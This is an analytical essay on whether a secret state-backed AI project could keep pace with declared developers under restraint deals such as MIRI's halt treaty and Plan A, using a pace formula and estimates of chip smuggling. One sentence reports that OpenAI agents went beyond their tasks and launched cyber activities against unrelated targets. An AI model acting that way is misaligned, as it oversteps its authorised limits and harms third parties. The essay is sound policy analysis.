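# Could a covert AI project keep pace if open frontier development were also restrained?

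## The argument and the terms it needs

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems of the day, nearly all of which come from a few companies in the United States and China. Some researchers, executives and officials want states to agree to slow its development. A restraint deal is an agreement between states that halts, caps or slows the development of more capable AI. A covert project is a secret, state-backed effort to develop AI beyond what such a deal allows. Its progress is naturally compared with the open frontier, which is the most capable AI that declared projects develop, whether or not they publish their models.

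The dispute about covert projects starts with the objection that, under any deal nobody can fully verify, one side will stop while the other carries on in secret and wins. Behind this objection is a condition stated by Wagman (2026) in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt, often hear the objection applied to China, with Beijing signing a deal and then starting a secret programme. Complete verification is not available to resolve the dispute. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that detailed rules for mobile AI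 devices in areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles.

Defenders of a deal answer that a covert project would progress slowly, mainly because it would have few chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan he describes, relays an estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a project running on the remainder would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the same plan for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, write that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the transparent projects.

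Critics reply that the deal also slows the declared projects. As a hypothetical example, suppose a covert project starts level with everyone else and moves at 20% of the pace at which the frontier advanced before the deal. In five years it makes one year's worth of progress at the old rate. Its position relative to the declared projects then depends on how far they advanced in the same five years.

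| Pace of the open frontier | Open frontier's progress in five years | Covert project's progress | Covert project's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the old pace | 5 years' worth | 1 year's worth | 4 years' worth behind |
| 20% | 1 year's worth | 1 year's worth | level |
| 0% | none | 1 year's worth | 1 year's worth ahead |

If the open frontier moves at pace *o*, the covert project moves at pace *c*, and the project starts *g* years' worth of progress behind, then its deficit after *t* years is *g* + (*o* − *c*)*t*. If the frontier stands still, the project catches up after *g*/*c* years. In that case, a project that starts one year behind and makes 20% of a year's worth of progress each year needs five years to catch up.

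Defenders have good reason to attack this case's assumption that *c* stays the same when *o* changes, because followers copy leaders and a slower leader gives them less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, estimates that Chinese developers trail American ones by six to seven months and would trail by 13 to 14 if they could not follow closely behind. They can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), adopt efficiency gains that others have already proven, or benefit from espionage. Half of the covert project's 20% might come from such borrowing, in proportion to what the open frontier produced. In that case, with the open frontier at 20%, the project would move at 12% and slip gradually behind. With the open frontier at 0%, it would move at 10% and lead by half a year's worth of progress after five years, instead of a full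 year's worth. ChinaTalk's figures describe companies in open competition, so they support the mechanism but don't measure its effect on a secret project. The objection is also only a partial defence, because any progress would eventually put the covert project ahead of an open frontier at a complete standstill.

### The political setting in 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, published Plan A in July 2026 as a scenario called *AI 2040*. It recommends a deal that would delay superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* reported that the group wants a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China.

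In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, urged developers to pace frontier development. He cited an episode in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks and launched cyber activities against unrelated targets. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate on limits and governments to seek global coordination, particularly with China. He added that agreements with authoritarian governments must deal with the risk of secret non-compliance, which is the same risk a covert project poses.

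Later that month Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Its agenda is much narrower than a restraint deal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as an exchange of practices for testing models before release and a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi asked that AI always remain under human control, and Beijing opposed new American rules on remote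 access to advanced chips (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). None of these reported commitments limits model training.

In November, Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* noted that both governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Pressure on them continued. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). An autumn poll cited in josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026) found that 64% of Americans say AI is developing too fast. The opposing argument is about lost time. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs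 on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, who put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called parameters or weights. Training sets these values. In the main stage of training, the developer's computers pass text through the network, compare its prediction of the next piece of text with what actually came next, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this over trillions of words can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Developers then train the model further on conversations and on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as programming problems.

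Anthropic, in a paper that urges democracies to protect their lead, calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models. It comes from chips, which inspectors can count more easily than any other ingredient. According to MIRI, Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML is the only company that makes the lithography machines this manufacturing requires, though China has an emerging supply chain of its own. Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under its proposed agreement. Much of the later argument depends on where the true number falls in this fifty-fold range, which nobody knows.

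Algorithms are the methods used to build and train a model, including the network's design, the training procedure, and the many small techniques that keep a large training run from wasting its chips. Data is what the network trains on. Developers increasingly generate or select it with methods that are themselves being researched, so MIRI treats data largely as part of algorithms. Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods and data that let the same computing power produce a more capable model. Inspectors can film a chip factory, but ideas are much harder to monitor because they can travel in a published paper or an engineer's memory.

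A small number of researchers produce the algorithms. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to progress at the frontier. A MIRI researcher's gut estimate is that without the top 500, algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its current rate. Researchers also need chips, because most ideas fail and finding the ones that work takes experiments, which often involve training many small models. AI systems have begun to do part of this work too, and Amodei says they are now helping to develop more powerful models across the industry. As they do more of it, inspectors can infer less about what a hidden project can achieve from a count of human experts.

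A trained model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training. According to 80,000 Hours, most of the leading Chinese companies release their best models as open-weight models, which anyone can download. No later agreement could recall every copy. A state could also keep private copies of a pre-deal model, meaning one trained before the restraint deal took effect.

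Running a model, which engineers call inference, uses its weights to compute answers without changing them. One copy may need only a few chips, although thousands running at once can fill a large data centre. Some proposals would restrict training while still allowing inference. In a Nautilus interview, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, suggest a pause of about ten years during which factories would make only chips that can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would limit the scale of training while preserving access to current AI applications.

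A covert project could start at the pre-deal frontier by using a saved or stolen model file, and would need only enough computing power to run the model. To go further, it must train a new model and divide its hidden chips among three jobs: training that model, running experiments, and running copies of existing models that help with the research.

### Effective compute

Better methods can substitute for missing chips, so analysts combine the two in one quantity called effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

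Suppose a declared developer trains its best pre-deal model on 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, and a covert project has 50,000. With the same methods and training time, the project has one-twentieth of the developer's effective compute. If its researchers then find methods that get five times as much out of each chip, its 50,000 chips do the work of 250,000, and it reaches a quarter of the developer's pre-deal level. With a twentyfold efficiency gain, it matches that level without adding chips. This takes a little over four years if efficiency doubles every year, or about thirteen if it doubles every three years.

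Capability rises less than proportionally with effective compute. ChinaTalk points out that each further step takes a multiple of the computing power that the last one took, so a project with a twentieth of the chips is not twenty times worse. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours, yet the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Copying explains a good part of why the gap is so small, so the comparison overstates how well a project working alone would keep up.

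The multiplication also makes efficiency gains seem to transfer across scales more easily than they do. MIRI notes that many new methods need testing at large scale before anyone can rely on them. A technique that doubles efficiency in a small experiment may do much less in a large training run, and a project with few chips has limited ability to check.

### Matching the frontier, reaching danger and holding a lead

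People often conflate three questions about covert AI projects: whether such a project matches the open frontier, whether it reaches a dangerous capability at all, and whether its lead would matter.

Whether a covert project can match the frontier depends on its speed relative to the declared projects. Rodriguez and Cox's statement that a covert project could not keep pace answers only this question, and it depends on the plan they were summarising, in which declared projects continue to advance under a ceiling that both governments raise together. The same statement about a deal that halts everyone would need a different defence, because a covert project would then gain on the declared projects by making any progress at all.

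When a project reaches a dangerous capability depends on its absolute progress. Suppose the danger begins two years beyond the frontier at signing, measured at the old rate of progress. A project that moves at a steady 20% of that rate arrives in year ten, whatever the declared projects do. If half its pace came from borrowing their work, a halt to those projects would delay its arrival to year twenty, even though the project would take the lead. A halt can therefore worsen the declared projects' relative position and still delay the danger.

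MIRI's defence of its treaty is mostly of this absolute kind. It accepts that some chips and research will leak, but hopes the leakage will be too small to sustain a serious attempt at superintelligence. It expects the hidden stock of chips to shrink as they wear out and monitoring continues. Astral Codex Ten stresses an opposing trend: better chips and algorithms could one day let academic-grade hardware train what now takes a data centre the size of a city. Nobody can say in advance which trend will win, and a halt would make it harder to tell, because no declared project would be left to show what the latest methods can do. One remedy is a closely supervised "shadow" project with as many chips as a cheat might have, though it could itself produce the superintelligence that the treaty is meant to prevent. MIRI considers this remedy but takes no firm position on it.

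Whether a covert project's lead would matter depends on which danger is feared. One is coercion by a state with a strategic lead, meaning an advantage in AI large and lasting enough to change what it can force on another state. A covert project could be ahead on every test without having a strategic lead. Strong declared projects are part of the protection against coercion, so an official who fears it has a reason to keep them advancing. Another danger is that people lose control of a superintelligence they have built, and here a project in second place is as dangerous as one in first. An official who fears this may prefer to stop the declared projects too, and accept that a covert project would then be ahead.

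## What the covert project has to keep pace with

The terms of a restraint deal determine how fast the open frontier advances, and so how fast a covert project must advance to keep up. A deal can restrain computing power, algorithms, or both. MIRI's Technical Governance Team proposed in November 2025 to halt both. The AI Futures Project's Plan A lets computing power grow and holds algorithms back, while a variant does the opposite. A more drastic proposal would have governments dismantle the AI chipmaking industry. A covert project with the same chips and researchers could fall steadily behind under one of these deals and catch up under another.

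### The condition for catching up

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so two developers are easier to compare in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Here *k* is the natural logarithm of the factor by which a developer's computing power grows in a year, and *a* is the same measure for its algorithmic efficiency. Doubling in a year gives a value of 0.69, tripling gives 1.10, and no growth gives zero. If a developer's stock of chips shrinks, its *k* is negative.

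The diffusion share, *d*, is the fraction of the open frontier's algorithmic progress that reaches the covert project. It runs from 0, if nothing gets through, to 1, if everything does. Effective compute then grows at these yearly rates:

- open frontier: *k*(open) + *a*(open)
- covert project: *k*(covert) + *a*(covert) + *d* × *a*(open)

Here *a*(covert) counts only the progress that the project does not take from the open side. The project gains ground when its rate is the higher of the two. Subtracting *d* × *a*(open) from both rates gives the condition:

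*k*(covert) + *a*(covert) > *k*(open) + (1 − *d*) × *a*(open)

The covert project has to match the part of the open frontier's yearly progress that it can't copy. This includes all the gains from new chips, since reading about a chip isn't enough to make one, but only the gains from new algorithms that don't leak.

A project can meet the condition and still stay behind for a long time. If the open side starts with twenty times as much effective compute, the gap is about 3.0 in natural logarithms, which would take thirty years to close at a gain of 0.1 a year and six years at 0.5. The project also has to make discoveries that open researchers don't soon make themselves, since a method that everybody has by the following year gives only a year's advantage.

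### A halt on training and research

MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need official approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would cover new models trained with about as much computation as some that anyone could already download in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. MIRI sets the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model.

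Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) together outside monitored sites. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses half of that, 16 of them reach 10²² operations in about two weeks but need four years to reach 10²⁴. Small offenders would therefore stay far below the banned scale. But a state with 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents, the low end of MIRI's guess at what would escape monitoring, would pass 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days.

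A limit on training alone would not stop frontier progress, because better methods would get more capability out of the same number of operations. MIRI cites an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability have fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year, and to less than one after three, to keep people from building more capable systems. Progress also comes in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

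MIRI would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable. It thinks inspectors could enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Medium-sized training runs would be allowed to use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar method in one would be evidence of forbidden research.

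With both bans in force, the open frontier would stay at the level of the best pre-deal models. Both *k*(open) and *a*(open) are then zero, and so is the right-hand side of the condition, so any net progress by the covert project narrows the gap. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario, points out that a shutdown produces no new algorithms to leak, so the diffusion share stops mattering too.

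That progress could be very slow. A project that improved its effective compute by 5% a year would need 61 years to close a twentyfold gap. Its chips would also wear out. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan understood that most AI processors break after about five years of use. If a fifth of a project's remaining chips failed each year and it could not replace them, it would have to improve its methods by 25% a year just to keep its effective compute from falling. But MIRI thinks the halt might have to last for decades, which would give even a slow project time. MIRI accepts that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a covert superintelligence against the danger of ending the agreement and building one themselves.

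Whether progress at the open frontier falls to zero also depends on who signs the deal. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the deal bound only the United States and China, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Timing affects the other side of the condition, *a*(covert). MIRI wants governments to act before anyone trains a model that can automate much of AI development, because such a model could find algorithms that make up for missing chips. If a covert project already had a copy of such a model when the halt began, *a*(covert) might be high from the start.

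### A ceiling that two governments raise together

In Plan A's scenario, large-scale AI research stops for about six months in 2029, and the United States and China start raising the ceiling in the early 2030s. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the planners, says he wants progress every year without an intelligence explosion, a runaway phase in which AI speeds up its own development.

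The planners want most of this progress to come from additional chips. A reply in the discussion of *Additional Research for Plan A* gives the reason: "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't." To slow algorithmic progress, governments would limit the rate of improvement directly and require near-total openness. Under the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, companies would do frontier research in data centres whose code and experiments anyone could inspect. Model weights would stay inside, protected by a limit of about one megabyte per second on all outgoing data. Companies would have less reason to pay for research into better algorithms, because they would have to share any they found with every rival at once. People still dispute whether publishing so much is wise, since a covert project could read it too.

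Suppose that open computing power doubles every year, every open algorithm reaches the covert project (*d* = 1), and the project's stock of chips stays fixed. The condition becomes:

*a*(covert) > 0.69

The project's own algorithms must then improve more than twofold a year, on top of everything it copies. On a logarithmic scale, a twofold improvement is 63% of the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI cites for the whole field, which had thousands of researchers and most of the world's AI chips. A secret team would have to make nearly two-thirds as much progress alone, all of it from work the open field had missed. If open computing power doubles every year, the claim that a covert project could not keep pace looks sound.

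The doubling is the weak point, because the ceiling limits capability but not the number of chips. *k*(open) should be based on the computing power used to train the best permitted model. If declared companies double their chips but the ceiling lets them increase training compute by only 50%, the remaining chips run more copies of existing models, and *k*(open) is 0.41 instead of 0.69.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments stop raising the ceiling in the mid-2030s, near the level of the best human minds, and plan to spend about ten years using AIs at that level to work out how to make more capable ones safe. During this pause, as under a halt, the covert project would have to keep pace with a fixed level of capability, though the declared side would still have vastly more chips.

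Critics also doubt that regulators could slow algorithmic progress much. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion imagines an Indian company publishing details of a training dataset that makes its model smoother to use and, it turns out, slightly cleverer. European and American companies copy the technique before American officials have made any progress with their Indian counterparts, and everyone keeps scaling it up. This critic doubts that such a system could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold. A second participant reported that one of the planners had conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, because openness might not slow algorithmic progress enough.

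Failure on this point would not by itself let a covert project overtake open development. If open algorithms improve faster and some of the improvements don't leak, the right-hand side of the condition rises. More improvements would also leak, so the covert project would advance faster but still fall further behind.

A ceiling could also narrow the gap at the start, because declared companies that trail the leaders can lawfully build up to it. A covert project run by a trailing country might then begin only slightly behind. One reader objected that the United States would lose its whole lead this way. The AI Futures Project's answer relies on detection. In its scenario, lie detectors and better monitoring have made both governments very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. MIRI acknowledges the loss of the American lead as one drawback of its own agreement.

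### A cap on chips while algorithms advance

The researcher Tom Davidson objects that Plan A adds "dry tinder". The stock of chips grows while the deal holds, and if the deal broke down, the owners could quickly redirect the chips to research that could set off an intelligence explosion. *Additional Research for Plan A* mentions a variant that would meet his objection by restricting mainly chips instead of algorithms. The variant would also be easier to enforce. A contributor to the scenario, who calls it "Plan A*", guesses that it would gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures, but shows no calculation. Algorithms would still improve, but more slowly, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments.

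This exchange has a drawback under the pace condition. Suppose the open frontier's effective compute grows threefold a year under both designs. In Plan A, computing power doubles each year and algorithms become 1.5 times as efficient. In the variant, computing power stays fixed and algorithms become three times as efficient.

The result then depends on how much leaks. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* gives what it calls very rough guesses of the share of algorithmic progress that would leak under three arrangements: about 67% if nearly all research were public; about 47% if researchers worked inside a security boundary but could go home, and auditors published redacted reports; and about 14% if researchers lived on site and could not communicate with anyone outside. Most of the progress that would not leak is hard to carry away, such as very large datasets. To gain ground, a project with a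 fixed stock of chips would have to improve its own algorithms each year by more than the following factors.

| Share of open algorithmic progress that leaks | Plan A: chips ×2, algorithms ×1.5 | Variant: chips fixed, algorithms ×3 |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 47% | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 14% | 2.8 | 2.6 |

Sealing the research off raises the bar from 2.3 to 2.8 if growth comes from chips, but from 1.4 to 2.6 if it comes from algorithms. A deal that caps chips therefore depends much more on keeping secrets, and the transparency supplement says that secrecy strong enough to resist determined states is incredibly difficult to achieve. With 67% leakage, leaks alone would improve the covert project's methods 2.1-fold a year under the variant, compared with 1.3-fold under Plan A.

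These figures probably make the variant look worse than it is. Algorithms would be unlikely to keep improving threefold a year if researchers could not get more chips to test them. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion estimated, without giving evidence, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If the cap halved the logarithmic rate of improvement, algorithms would improve by a factor of 1.7 a year. At 67% leakage, the project would then need to improve its own methods by a factor of only 1.2 a year to gain on the frontier, but leaks would improve its algorithms by a factor of 1.4 a year instead of 2.1.

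### Taking the chip industry apart

Another participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion asked why governments willing to sign Plan A would not also destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the factories that make them, the most advanced lithography machines and the equipment for building those machines. Governments could also disperse the engineers so that their know-how faded. The participant thinks governments can control physical objects more competently than research, and guesses that if the deal then failed, states would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier models again, giving diplomats time to revive the deal.

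MIRI considers the same step and estimates that rebuilding would take perhaps a decade or more. It chose to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using today's AI, and it accepts that a state that openly broke the agreement could move quickly.

The best evidence on rebuilding comes from China's attempt to make its own extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, the type that prints the finest circuits. A participant in the same discussion quoted press reports that former ASML engineers in China completed a prototype in 2025. It had not yet produced working chips, and the government's target for that was 2028. If the effort began around 2019, as the participant thinks, meeting that target would take about nine years in total, with experienced staff and parts from the existing supply chain. A country rebuilding an industry it had run before might need less time, or more if it had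 also lost its suppliers.

Destroying chips does not erase model files, so a covert project would still have to beat the best model from before the deal. The right-hand side of the pace condition is zero, as under a halt, but the declared side also loses most of its ability to train a successor. In Plan A, the open world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, so a covert project with 100,000 chips would be tiny by comparison. If the world had scrapped its chips, the same project might own the largest AI cluster anywhere.

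A Plan A co-author raised this objection in the AI Futures Project's discussion. The co-author imagined negotiators in 2040 still arguing about how to restart declared development, while a covert project had made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and was a few years from automating AI research. The co-author was unsure, however, and thought dismantling might still be as good as Plan A or better. The proposer answered that the covert project could not replace its broken chips and that spies would have a more than 70% chance of finding it.

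### Catching up and getting closer to danger

The pace condition covers only the covert project's position relative to the open frontier. The project's absolute progress towards a dangerous capability is its total growth, including borrowed work, or *k*(covert) + *a*(covert) + *d* × *a*(open).

Suppose a covert project improves its own methods by 50% each year and receives 67% of the progress open researchers make. Its stock of chips stays fixed in the first three rows of the table. In the last row, a fifth of its remaining chips fail each year and no factory can replace them.

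| Deal | Open frontier's growth per year | Covert project's growth per year | Gap between them | Time for the project to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | none | ×1.5 | narrows by a third a year | 5.7 years |
| Moving ceiling (chips ×2, algorithms ×1.5) | ×3 | ×2.0 | widens by half a year | 3.4 years |
| Capped chips (algorithms ×3) | ×3 | ×3.1 | narrows by 4% a year | 2.0 years |
| Dismantled chip industry | none | ×1.2 | narrows by a sixth a year | 12.6 years |

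Under the halt, the covert project gains on the open frontier every year but takes 5.7 years to multiply its effective compute tenfold. Under the moving ceiling, it falls further behind every year but takes only 3.4 years. Which policy looks safer therefore depends on whether an official looks at the project's gap with the frontier or at its own progress.

The real difference in the covert project's progress may be larger than the table shows, because the table assumes the same research pace under every deal. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, people everywhere could use the newest permitted models, so a covert team could use them for at least some of its ordinary work. Under a halt, it would have only pre-deal models.

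The table also doesn't show how close the declared projects themselves get to the dangerous threshold. Under a moving ceiling, they deliberately move towards it, ahead of any covert project, and everyone relies on the two governments to stop raising the ceiling in time. A halt keeps them as far from the threshold as they were when the agreement was signed.

But a halt may have to last longer. Plan A's supporters want to finish within a decade or two because they expect any deal to break down eventually. MIRI thinks a pause of, say, five years might reduce the risk a good deal but might not be enough. By the table's figures, the covert project's effective compute would grow about 870-fold in ten years under a steadily rising ceiling. Under a halt, it would take about 17 years to grow that much, and would grow 3,300-fold in twenty. If the hidden chips wore out and nobody could replace them,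 it would grow only 38-fold in twenty years.

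## What the project starts with

A covert project's growth multiplies what it has when the deal begins. A project that starts with the best pre-deal model and 500,000 chips is well ahead of one that starts with a downloaded model and 10,000 chips, even if both improve at the same rate. The models are easier to describe because developers have already built them, while the number of chips that would remain outside a deal's controls is mostly guesswork.

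### What a developer has besides the model

The weights are a frontier developer's most valuable file, but they aren't enough to train a successor. The developer also has training code that divides a run among thousands of chips and resumes it when some of them fail. It has filtered training text and large collections of practice tasks, with programs that check the answers. Its staff also know things that nobody wrote down, such as which settings make a large run go wrong and which promising ideas have already failed.

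A government with a cooperative frontier developer on its territory could keep all of this. The weights would not degrade, but the rest would lose value over time. Engineers leave and forget what they knew, and code written for a huge cluster of identical chips may need rewriting for a smaller cluster with a greater mix of chips.

Outsiders can rebuild some of the missing knowledge. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the AI research group Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies also built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, within months of OpenAI's first one, some with several times less training compute. But these imitators knew their goal was achievable, whereas a covert project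 trying to go beyond the old frontier would not know whether most of its ideas could work.

### What an old model is good for

The most direct way to reuse a model is to keep training it. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by training its earlier model V3 further. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and R1 about a fifth more in total. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, V3 scores 133 and the May 2025 version of R1 scores 142. This was a large gain for little computation, but it came from a new training method that OpenAI had already shown to work. Epoch AI considers the efficiency gain from reasoning much larger than that from most other innovations, so a covert project could not count on finding another like it.

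Without a new method, the project has to add computation, and the old weights save only part of the total. Suppose the old model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations and the project wants a successor with three times as much training. Starting from nothing would take 15 × 10²⁶ operations. Starting from the old weights would take 10 × 10²⁶, a saving of one third. For a successor with ten times as much training, the saving is only a tenth. These figures favor the project because they assume that continued training works as well as a fresh run of the same total size. An old network has a fixed size and design, and using a better design often means starting again.

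An old model can also write training material for a new one. It can attempt a mathematics problem a hundred times, a program can discard the wrong answers, and the new model can train on the right ones. The new model may then do better than the old one. This works best where a computer can check the answers, because elsewhere the old model's mistakes are more likely to end up in the training data.

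A developer can distil a large model into smaller ones by training them on its outputs. DeepSeek did this with R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on a mathematics test, compared with 97.3% for R1, but only 49.1% on a test of difficult science questions, compared with 71.5% for R1. A model of that size needs about a fifth of the computation per word, so a project short of chips could run about five times as many copies, though each would be less capable.

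From several such cases, Epoch AI guesses that a developer can catch up with a stronger rival using several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less, by training on the rival's outputs (distillation). Because this gain depends on having a stronger model to imitate, a project that already has the best pre-deal model couldn't use distillation to pass the old frontier under a halt, though it could use it to make its models cheaper to run. Under a moving ceiling, the project could imitate newer permitted models if it could collect enough of their outputs.

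Old models can also do part of the research. Forethought, a research organisation, notes that AI companies already use them to write code and analyse papers.

The project would still need chips for experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that can study their rivals' methods and models, spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, according to Epoch AI. Companies like these probably also have to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on practice tasks, because imitation alone rarely produces good reasoning across many subjects. A covert project that holds the old weights therefore wouldn't have to repeat the work of reaching the old frontier, but it would still have to do most of the work of going further.

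### States without a frontier developer

A state with no frontier developer could start from an open-weight model. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which it would have matched the leading model of the time. They counted a match if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the test results. If they had required the open model to have the higher score, the lag would have been six months.

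Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, is an example of such a lag. It scored 151.6 on the index, between OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). On average, open models were 8 points behind, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. And leading companies don't always release their best models, so the comparison omits some frontier models. Later results on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page also show longer lags, of six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026 and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

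Even so, the open models are useful. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), almost nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and multi-step tasks that drove Anthropic's growth.

A state without a developer could therefore begin perhaps four to seven months behind. Under a halt, a project that progressed at 20% of the pre-halt pace would close that gap in roughly two to three years. Such a state would probably be slower, because it would have the weights but not the unpublished code, the practice tasks or the experienced staff, and probably fewer chips. At 5% of the pre-halt pace, it would need 7 to 12 years to catch up.

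The lag might also be longer by the time anyone signs a deal. Epoch AI notes that companies keep changing their minds about publishing weights, and that the Chinese company Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases. If the best open developers stopped publishing two years before a deal, a state that depended on them would start more than two years behind.

### How many chips might escape a deal

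MIRI's range of 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents is one researcher's guess and isn't based on a model. The researcher expects inspectors to find the vast majority of existing chips and effectively all new ones.

The AI Futures Project estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China prepares competently for a year before the deal and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. The planners see an 80% chance that the true share lies within this range. Their median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which doesn't account for the chance that someone later detects the project. In one branch of the scenario, they assume a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

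These figures are much higher than MIRI's mostly because they are for a later date. With Plan A's 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, the AI Futures Project's interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. Epoch AI put the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents at about the end of 2025. The same percentages of that stock give 20,000 to 280,000, which is entirely within MIRI's range.

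Chip smuggling offers a check on both estimates because it shows how much computing power has already escaped controls. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median was about a third of China's AI computing power and about as much as the American developer xAI had at the time.

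Epoch's researchers estimated this figure in two ways. Indictments and press investigations described almost 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. The researchers discounted these allegations for possible errors, then scaled them up, assuming that about a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, though the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. This gave a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the estimated volume each one handled, which gave about 700,000. ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000.

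Trade statistics provide some later evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per H100-equivalent in the largest American indictment, the gap of about $3 billion would buy roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents. This figure covers only one route, and it is consistent with the estimate but doesn't narrow it much.

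The smuggled chips amounted to about 3% of the world's stock, more than twice the upper end of the AI Futures Project's interval. This is a reason to be cautious about the claim that a deal could keep leakage below 1%. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Epoch counted chips that many separate companies bought in a country where selling them is legal. A covert project would have to gather its chips under one authority and run them for years in a country with foreign inspectors. Those inspectors could still find a chip after it had crossed the border, the point at which an export control has already failed.

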